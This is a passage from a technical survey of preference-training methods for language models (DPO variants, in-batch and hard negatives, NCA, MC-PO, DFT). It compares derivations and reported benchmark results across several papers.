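The weight ω is larger when the two prompts are more alike, based on a separate model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the prompts, and the weights in a row add up to one. The printed formula sets d equal to a cosine, which is highest for similar prompts, but the text describes d as a distance, and only a distance gives similar prompts more weight. With τ = 0.5, three rejected responses whose prompts are at distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.9 get weights of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09.

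Each response in this table keeps its own prompt. This saves computation because the batch already contains every likelihood the loss needs. But Z(x) no longer cancels as it does in DPO, because the difference β log Z(x_i) − β log Z(x_j) is zero only when the prompts are the same. If the difference is 2, two responses with equal implicit rewards differ by 2 in actual reward, and the first should win 88% of comparisons, not 50%. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of Z and that the weights suppress pairs with dissimilar prompts. They list the assumption of a constant Z among the method's limitations.

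They trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred responses in the test set.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| RPO, all cells weighted equally | 68.4% |
| RPO, weight of 0.8 on the diagonal | 69.9% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs broken up | 75.0% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs kept | 78.5% |

Weighting all borrowed answers equally did worse than borrowing none, while giving more weight to answers from similar prompts did better. The percentages in that comparison are multiples of 1/512, which suggests about 512 test prompts and standard errors of around two points, so only the larger differences are clear. The gain over DPO was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where similarity-weighted RPO won 38.9% of comparisons and DPO won 30.8%, than on summarisation, where they won 50.0% and 48.8%.

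The weights multiply the rewards inside σ, so they also lower the effective β. A diagonal cell with a weight of 0.54 has an effective β of 0.054, compared with DPO's 0.1. This could explain some of RPO's advantage, but not all of it, because equal weights lower it further and gave the worst result.

### Borrowed text against altered text

Scoring each borrowed answer after the same prompt is a fairer test of in-batch negatives as wrong answers. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) does this with an InfoNCE loss whose scores are DPO's implicit rewards. Since all K answers follow the same prompt, Z(x) cancels again. The method needs no human preferences, because it treats the original text as the preferred response and everything else as rejected.

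They compare four sources of negatives:

- batch negatives, which are the continuations of other prompts
- altered text, in which the model replaces about 15% of the tokens in the original
- truncated text, which stops at a random point
- text that the model generates in full

The implicit reward changes the weakness described above without removing it. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, even for a borrowed answer with a likelihood of e⁻⁴⁰. With 11 negatives, the loss is log 12, or 2.48, and each negative gets one twelfth of the weight. Training then lowers the likelihood of answers the model would never have given, the kind of update that Ren and Sutherland blame for squeezing. Feng and colleagues concede that any reasonable language model can already distinguish real text from noise, so they train the model to do it better than the reference model does.

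On Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written responses, GPT-3.5 compared the answers of OpenLlama-3B with the human ones:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT, 200 further steps | 50.5% |
| SFT, 1,000 further steps | 52.2% |
| DPO, with unhelpful answers written by GPT-3.5 | 55.5% |
| Generated negatives | 56.0% |
| Generated negatives, ranked | 64.3% |
| Mixture of batch, altered and truncated negatives | 57.6% |
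| Mixture, ranked | 60.8% |

"Ranked" means that the loss also orders the negatives by their similarity to the original text. Ranking raised the score by 8.3 points with generated negatives and by 3.2 with the mixture, so it mattered at least as much as the source of the negatives. Only three of the mixture's 11 negatives came from the batch. In a smaller comparison with four ranked negatives of a single kind, batch and truncated negatives performed similarly, and both did slightly better than altered text.

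Continuing an encyclopedia article from its first 15% was a harder test for batch negatives. Training with four ranked batch negatives lowered the win rate from 50.8% to 45.5%. The win rate reached 53.8% only when Feng and colleagues averaged the trained model's parameters with the SFT model's, weighting the SFT model at 90%. They suspect that the negatives were too noisy because it is hard to predict from an article's opening how it will continue.

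The contrast can also run down the columns, comparing one answer's likelihood after different prompts. This helps with language models because the answer's length and general fluency are the same in every cell. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses both rows and columns. Its prompts combine one question with different sets of principles, such as being helpful or harmless, and the model writes an answer under each set. Training then raises the likelihood of each answer under its own principles relative to the others. After three rounds, without any preference labels, Mistral-7B's answers beat the original model's in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and 77% on harmlessness prompts. Fränken and colleagues warn that optimising this objective too far can produce gibberish, and they limit the number of early training steps to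 prevent it. Their negatives are much closer to the true answers than most borrowed negatives are, because every answer in a table addresses the same question.

Scoring every answer in a batch against every prompt takes a lot of computation for a language model. A system that represents prompts and answers separately can encode K of each and compare them quickly, but a language model has to read every answer again after every prompt. *ENIGMA* (2025) reports that a simple version of this method made each training step about ten times slower, while a version that compares compact representations within the batch added at most about 20% overhead.

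### Sharing scores between users

In-batch negatives suit recommendation better, because the answer is a short title and most titles in a catalogue are wrong for a given user. In *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a language model to predict from a user's history the next book, artist or game they will choose. Their method, NAPO, raises the likelihood of the true item relative to several negatives, using log-likelihoods without a reference model.

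NAPO reuses likelihoods that the model has already computed for other users, which avoids recomputing every title's likelihood after every history. This is a cruder substitution than KTO's. A science-fiction title's likelihood after a science-fiction reader's history replaces its likelihood after another user's history, and the two may differ greatly. Ding and colleagues therefore share likelihoods only between the most similar users, whom they identify with a small conventional recommender.

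The table shows how often the model recommended the item the user chose. S-DPO is an earlier extension of DPO to several negatives.

| Method | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| S-DPO with shared negatives | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| NAPO without sharing | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| NAPO | 74.6% | 69.6% |

Sharing negatives within a batch accounts for nearly all of NAPO's gain and helps S-DPO by a similar amount. This is the clearest success for in-batch negatives among the four methods, but it is a success at ranking items. Ding and colleagues don't use the shared scores to estimate any sum over wrong answers, and likelihoods computed after other users' histories would be unsuitable for that.

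### False negatives and batch size

Some answers borrowed from other prompts are right. "Could you tell me more about what you need?" is an acceptable reply to many vague requests, and a refusal written for one dangerous prompt suits most others. Marking every cell off the table's diagonal as wrong turns these acceptable pairings into false negatives, and training on them will teach the model to avoid such replies.

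InfoNCE penalises generic answers even when every label is correct, because its ideal score divides by p(y), the answer's overall frequency. If a request for clarification should follow a certain prompt 20% of the time and makes up 5% of all answers, its ratio is 4. A specific answer that should follow the same prompt 10% of the time but makes up 0.01% of all answers has a ratio of 1,000. InfoNCE ranks the specific answer higher, although it should be half as likely. A language model trained to use its own log-likelihood as this score would therefore learn the wrong likelihoods. Some researchers want this penalty. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) subtracts each response's log-likelihood without the prompt and uses the result to set the margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

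Larger batches contain more near misses and false negatives. Suppose that one borrowed answer in 10,000 is a near miss for a given prompt and one in 50 is acceptable.

| Borrowed answers | Chance of a near miss | Chance of a false negative | Ceiling of InfoNCE's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07% | 13% | 2.1 nats |
| 63 | 0.6% | 72% | 4.2 nats |
| 1,023 | 10% | Almost 100% | 6.9 nats |

With 1,023 borrowed answers, about 20 would be acceptable replies, and usually none would be a near miss. The real rates depend on the data, but specific mistakes are rarer than generic replies in most chat datasets, so a bigger batch will tend to bring in false negatives before near misses.

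Weighting by similarity makes a near miss more likely, but it also makes the borrowed answer more likely to be correct, since similar prompts often share answers. Ding and colleagues therefore estimate their confidence that an item is truly negative. When the average confidence in a batch is low, they reduce the margin by which the true item must outscore the negatives. Using a fixed margin instead lowered accuracy on Goodreads from 74.6% to 72.4%. *ENIGMA* looks for "leaky negatives", supposed negatives that score almost as well as the true answers.

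The measured effects of batch size are modest. RPO's win rate was 71.5% with two prompts per processor, slightly below DPO's, and rose to 74.6% with four or six and 78.5% with eight. The memory of a single processor limited the table's size. NAPO levelled off sooner, with no further improvement from three sampled negatives per user, which sharing turned into 33. With one sampled negative, it already beat S-DPO with 15.

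If a batch lacks wrong answers that are nearly right, adding more answers to other prompts is a slow way to find them. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

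## Are wrong answers to the same prompt better negatives?

Wrong answers to the same prompt usually make better negatives than answers to other prompts, but the hardest ones aren't always the best. A wrong answer that the model is likely to give accounts for much of the probability a trainer wants to estimate, and losses with several negatives penalise it most. But it also tends to resemble the preferred response, and making a similar response less likely often makes the preferred one less likely too. The best evidence, which comes from coding problems, supports using rejected responses that are real attempts at the task but that the model would seldom write.

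### Finding the response from the better model

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* builds two losses on noise contrastive estimation, a method from 2010 that fits a probability model by training it to tell real data from noise. Training compares only the examples it is given, so it never requires a sum over every possible response.

The first loss, InfoNCA, comes from a guessing game. Someone mixes K responses to prompt x. One comes from the ideal model in DPO's derivation,

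p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

and the rest come from the reference model. (The letter α replaces the β of that derivation, because β here only scales the implicit reward.) If response i is the one from the ideal model, the probability of the whole set is the product of all K reference likelihoods, times exp(r_i/α) / Z(x). The product and Z(x) are the same for every i, so they cancel:

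q_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

This is the chance that response i came from the ideal model. If four responses have ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 3 and α is 1, the chances are 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01. The trained model makes its own guess from the implicit rewards r̂, and the loss compares the two:

L = −Σ_i q_i log [ exp r̂_i / Σ_j exp r̂_j ]

As α approaches zero, the best response's q approaches 1 and the others vanish. With only two responses, what remains is

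−log [ exp r̂_w / (exp r̂_w + exp r̂_l) ] = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore InfoNCA with two responses and a label that treats the better one as certain. Keeping the ratings has an advantage even for pairs. If two responses have ratings of 8 and 6 and α is 1, the best gap between their implicit rewards is 2, whereas DPO's best gap is infinite for a pair labelled once. But like DPO, InfoNCA doesn't fix the level of the likelihoods.

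### Why NCA fixes the level

The second loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), changes the game. There is now a single response, which came from either the ideal model or the reference model with equal probability. The chance that it came from the ideal model is

p*(y | x) / (p*(y | x) + p_ref(y | x)) = σ( log (p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) )

The trained model's guess is σ(r̂). It involves no second response, so a shift in r̂ has nothing to cancel against. For a pair with a certain label, the loss is

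L = −log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l)

The first term raises the likelihood of the preferred response and the second lowers it. They balance when r̂_w is log 2, or 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the preferred response should become about 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The last term has no such balance point and keeps lowering the likelihood of the rejected response, though ever more weakly.

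At the first step, NCA's update for a pair has the same direction as DPO's and half the size, so it can't prevent an initial fall in likelihood. The two losses behave differently once the likelihoods have moved. Suppose both have fallen, and the implicit rewards are −1 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one. DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.27. NCA pushes the preferred response up with strength 0.60 and the rejected one down with strength 0.06, so the preferred response should recover. In the earlier example of high and low endings, NCA's loss is slightly lower for the high ending (1.331) than for the low one (1.352), as it should be.

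After training on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, the likelihoods of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, as expected. Across eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, a Mistral model with seven billion parameters averaged 24.5% after SFT, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. The larger Mixtral 8×7B averaged 56.3%, 50.1% and 57.9%, respectively. The paper suggests that NCA suits tasks where the preferred response is close to a correct answer, and that DPO suits general chat. That agrees with the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, in which NCA scored lower than DPO on chat benchmarks.

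Trained on all four rated responses per UltraFeedback prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA 7.52, against 7.34 for DPO trained on one pair per prompt. The extra responses may matter more than the loss. When people compared answers with those of ordinary DPO, they chose NCA's 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA's 56.9%. A version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three did about as well, at 58.1%.

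For rated responses, NCA estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/α) over the K responses. The derivation assumes that the responses come from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's came from many different models, so the average is a biased estimate of the reference model's Z(x). A larger K should make the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't remove this bias.

### A near miss and an absurd answer

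Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, arrive at InfoNCA's hard-label loss from a different direction. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, and maximise the probability that the preferred item comes first:

L = −log [ exp r̂_w / (exp r̂_w + Σ exp r̂_l) ]

where the sum runs over all the rejected items. Each item's share is its exp r̂ divided by the sum for all items, including the preferred one. Apart from the factor β, the gradient pushes each rejected item down with a strength equal to its share, and pulls the preferred item up with the total of those strengths.

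In the earlier question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" is the preferred answer, "Sydney" is a near miss and "Purple" is absurd. The table shows the shares under two kinds of score. The last column assumes that, with β = 0.1, training has raised the log-likelihood of "Canberra" by 0.3 and lowered those of "Sydney" by 5 and "Purple" by 40.

| Answer | Starting likelihood | Share, log-likelihood as score | Share, implicit reward at the start | Share, implicit reward later |
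|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.623 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Purple | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.333 | 0.011 |

When the scores are log-likelihoods, the near miss contributes almost all of the gradient. Implicit rewards all start at zero, so when they are used as scores, the absurd answer at first contributes as much as the near miss. Its share shrinks only after its likelihood has fallen a long way.

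The near miss also holds most of the wrong-answer probability that a trainer might want to estimate.

Softmax-DPO (S-DPO), a method from Chen, Tan and colleagues, draws its negatives at random from a catalogue. The table shows how often the model recommended the item the user chose.

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
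| S-DPO, three negatives | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain on Goodreads came from having more negatives, regardless of their form. The MovieLens percentages are multiples of 1/95, so S-DPO probably leads there by three users. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising as the number of negatives increased from one to 15. Chen, Tan and colleagues also found that the preferred item's implicit reward rose higher and more steadily under S-DPO than under DPO. S-DPO takes less compute than separate pairs because it scores the preferred item once for the whole set.

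*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) allows several preferred responses too, summing exp r̂ over them in the numerator. The paper proves a bound on the bias that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses per prompt, so halving the bound takes four times as many responses.

### Rejected responses as samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, give a statistical reason for preferring hard negatives. They treat preference training as fitting a probability distribution built from the implicit rewards:

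m(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp r̂(x, y) / N(x)

Here μ is any distribution a trainer can sample from, such as the reference model, and N(x) is the sum that makes m add up to one. Making the preferred response as probable as possible under m means minimising

L = −r̂(x, y_w) + log N(x)

The partition function N(x) can't be computed exactly, but a trainer can estimate it by averaging exp r̂ over the preferred response and some samples from μ. With one sample from μ, the resulting loss is the DPO loss minus the constant log 2. In this view, a rejected response is a sample that helps estimate N(x).

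The gradient of the exact loss shows which samples would help most:

∇L = −∇r̂(x, y_w) + average of ∇r̂(x, y) over responses y drawn from m

The average is over m, which gives more weight to responses with high implicit rewards. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, obtains approximate samples from such a distribution by starting at a training example and taking a few random steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues' method, MC-PO, takes one step, choosing the rejected response at random from several candidate responses to the prompt, with probability proportional to exp r̂.

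In the exact version, if μ is the reference model and β is 1, then exp r̂ is p / p_ref, so m is the trained model and N(x) is always one. The loss becomes ordinary SFT plus a constant. The pushes on the model's own samples average to zero, because its responses can't all become less likely at once. The same cancellation happens at the first step for any β. So if the rejected responses were a fair sample of the model's responses, they would on average add nothing to SFT at that step. They add something because a judge chose them for being worse.

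Chen, Liu and colleagues tested MC-PO by training an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt. They used the best response as the preferred one, discarded the second best and kept the other five as candidates. The scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers, as judged by Mistral Large.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | 20.5% | 53.4% |
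| DPO, one random negative | 33.7% | 60.3% |
| DPO, preferred response paired with every candidate | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| Softmax loss, three random negatives | 34.4% | 61.2% |
| MC-PO, one negative | 35.8% | 63.8% |
| MC-PO, three negatives | 37.4% | 66.2% |

Extra negatives helped when MC-PO selected them but made little difference when they were chosen at random. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave worse and more variable results. Removing the best candidates from the pool also hurt MC-PO, which suggests that good wrong answers are useful negatives. MC-PO added about 30% to training time.

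When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the candidates itself, MC-PO beat DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.8 on Arena-Hard. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement over other methods in this set-up to a lack of variety among the candidates. They also tested an online version that generated new responses during training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 72.6%, the same as online DPO with random negatives, but it led on Arena-Hard by 77.7% to 73.3%. They prove that the estimated gradient of log N(x) is unbiased if the preferred response is itself a sample from m. The proof doesn't cover the method they tested, because they chose the best of several responses, which isn't a fair sample.

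Training on hard negatives can badly damage a model. Chen, Liu and colleagues made a rejected response for each prompt by swapping two tokens in the preferred one. After DPO on these near-copies, the model won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. When the near-copy was instead one of several candidates for the rejected response, the win rate was 23.6% with random selection and 29.0% with MC-PO. They call MC-PO robust to this noise, but its win rate was 35.8% without the near-copies.

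### Negatives without preference labels

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, try to estimate the sum over all responses directly. Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) needs only prompts with good answers. Its loss is

L = −log p(y | x) + τ log Σ p(y′ | x)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every possible response y′ and τ is a constant. With τ = 1 the sum is one, its logarithm is zero and the loss is SFT. A smaller τ gives likely responses more weight. With τ = 0.5, the weights are proportional to squared likelihoods. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.50, "Sydney" 0.30 and many rare answers share the rest, "Sydney" gets a weight of 0.26 and the rare answers almost none.

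DFT estimates the sum from responses sampled from the base model before training. These responses have known sampling probabilities, unlike answers borrowed from other prompts, so importance weights can correct the estimate.

The gradient also divides by the estimated sum, which causes a further problem. If the true sum is 0.4 and two batches give estimates of 0.1 and 0.7, the estimates average 0.4, but their reciprocals average 5.7 instead of 2.5. Guo, Hong and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each prompt. Using only the latest batch clearly lowered accuracy. Even the running average uses few samples, since each prompt comes up only once per epoch.

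The preferred responses used to train Mistral-7B came from UltraFeedback, and the negatives came from the base model, which was told to be unhelpful. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 61.8% |
| SimPO | The model's own samples | 51.4% |
| SimPO with an SFT term | The model's own samples | 60.1% |
| DFT | The model's own samples | 62.8% |
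| SFT, then DPO | Labelled rejected responses | 63.0% |

DFT nearly matched SFT followed by DPO without training on rejected responses. But it scored only one point higher than SFT, and most of its lead over SimPO disappeared when SimPO also had an SFT term. On AlpacaEval 2 it did worse than SimPO and DPO after SFT. The experiment wasn't entirely free of preference labels either, because UltraFeedback's preferred responses were chosen using GPT-4's ratings.

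Guo, Hong and colleagues found that two samples per prompt at each step worked better than one, but four did worse, perhaps because of overfitting. Nobody checks that the samples are wrong, so DFT can also lower the likelihood of good answers. DFT2, a variant that needs less compute, uses length-normalised likelihoods and omits the importance weights. It scored 62.6%, which suggests that an accurate estimate of the sum contributed little.

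### Do harder negatives teach more?

According to the statistical argument, wrong answers are better negatives when the model assigns them high probability. But these answers often resemble the preferred response, which makes them risky negatives according to the work on likelihood displacement.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, train two models to get the benefit of near misses without the conflict. One learns to produce right answers and the other wrong answers. For a multiple-choice question, they pick the option with the largest difference between the two log-likelihoods. Mistral-7B scored 60.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 66.3% after SFT on right answers. Adding the second model raised this to 81.2%. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points.

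Near misses (wrong options for the same question) worked better as negatives than wrong options from other questions. Text from an unrelated test helped least, but still brought accuracy to about 70%. On new questions, SFT barely lowered the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answer. The second model, by contrast, learned to assign high likelihood to wrong answers and lower likelihood to right ones, though it had never trained on a right one.

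This is good evidence that near misses carry more information. It is little evidence on whether they are safe to use in DPO, because neither model is trained to lower the likelihood of any answer. Each is trained to raise the likelihood of its own examples, so the right answers keep their probability in the model trained on them. The two models together also can't easily generate text, which is why Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple choice.

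DPO gave a different result. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They trained each model with SFT on GPT-4o solutions that had passed tests, then with DPO on new problems. They varied only the source of the rejected response, which always failed a test. The preferred response was always a GPT-4o solution.

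Rejected responses from smaller models gave better results than the student's own failures in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, whether the student wrote those failures before or after SFT. Within each student size, results tended to be worse when the rejected responses were more likely under the reference model, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources of rejected responses, and likelihood varies along with model size and response length.

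A controlled test supports the link. For the 14-billion-parameter student, Cai and colleagues had each of five models write eight candidates per problem. They chose candidates with either a low or a high likelihood under the reference model, matching them closely for length and for the share of tests passed. The less likely candidates gave better results for all five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Compared with randomly chosen candidates, their advantage was at most 0.7 points, and for one model it was almost nothing.

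Very easy negatives did not help either. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 60.9% of problems after further SFT on the preferred responses alone, and the same share after DPO with gibberish as the rejected responses. Using failed programs written for other problems raised this to 62.0%, and using failed programs for the same problem raised it to 62.6%. Programs from other problems therefore gave about 60% of the gain over gibberish that same-problem programs gave. With the smallest student, programs from other problems did as well as same-problem ones, at 58.7% and 58.5%.

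The two papers measure difficulty differently, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the case for MC-PO. MC-PO picks responses whose likelihood has risen relative to the reference model, whereas Cai and colleagues looked at the likelihood under the reference model, so a response can be high on one measure and low on the other. MC-PO's candidates in Nectar also came from other models, and its lead on Arena-Hard shrank when the model wrote its own candidates. In both papers, the easiest negatives did poorly.

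### Did similar responses cause more displacement?

Cai and colleagues also tracked log-likelihoods on 512 fixed pairs, which allows a direct test of the conflict. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter student. The last column is the fall in the preferred response's log-likelihood divided by the growth of the gap.

| Author of the rejected responses | Problems solved | Preferred | Rejected | Fall per nat of gap |
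|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student, after SFT | 58.2% | −6.8 | −16.3 | 0.71 |
| The student, before SFT | 59.6% | −8.2 | −44.4 | 0.23 |
| A three-billion-parameter model | 62.6% | −10.2 | −63.5 | 0.19 |

The preferred response became less likely in every case. Its likelihood fell least with the student's own post-SFT failures, even though similar responses are expected to cause the most displacement. But the gap between the preferred and rejected responses also hardly grew. For each nat the gap gained, the preferred response lost nearly four times as much likelihood as it did with the smaller model's failures. Gradient entanglement predicts this for similar responses, since the shared part of the two gradients adds nothing to the gap.

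The size of the fall had almost no correlation with the final results across the sources (0.02). Cai and colleagues also rescaled the gradients with the method from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. With the three-billion-parameter model's failures, this reduced the fall from 10.2 to 5.9 nats. The share of problems solved by the student's most likely answer stayed at 64.3%, so falls of this size seem to have been harmless for coding.

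Using the student's own failures as rejected responses still did some damage. The 58.2% in the table is an average over four sampled programs, and it is below the 60.9% from further SFT with no rejected responses. When the student instead picked the most likely token at every step, it solved 63.3% of problems, slightly more than the 62.5% after further SFT. The sampled programs could get worse while the top answers didn't if the lost probability had gone to other wrong programs, but Cai and colleagues didn't measure where it went.

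### Has anyone measured both the estimate and the displacement?

No study appears to have measured both how accurately a set of negatives estimates the probability of wrong answers and how much the likelihood of the preferred response falls as a result. Cai and colleagues measured displacement without estimating any sum over responses. The main experiments on MC-PO report win rates, which measure neither the error in N(x) nor the likelihood of the preferred responses.

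The closest measurement of accuracy comes from a different task, entity linking, in which a model matches a name in a text to an entry in an encyclopedia. The list of entries is finite, so Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, could compare the gradient from a few negatives with the gradient of the full loss. They prove that the two agree on average if the negatives come from the model and the model already matches the true distribution. Some bias remains while the model is still training, but they found it much smaller with hard negatives than with random ones.

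The same comparison would be possible in preference training if the answers were short. With one-token answers, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, a researcher could compute the total probability of all wrong answers exactly, compare that total with the estimate from each kind of negative, and track how the preferred answer's probability changes.
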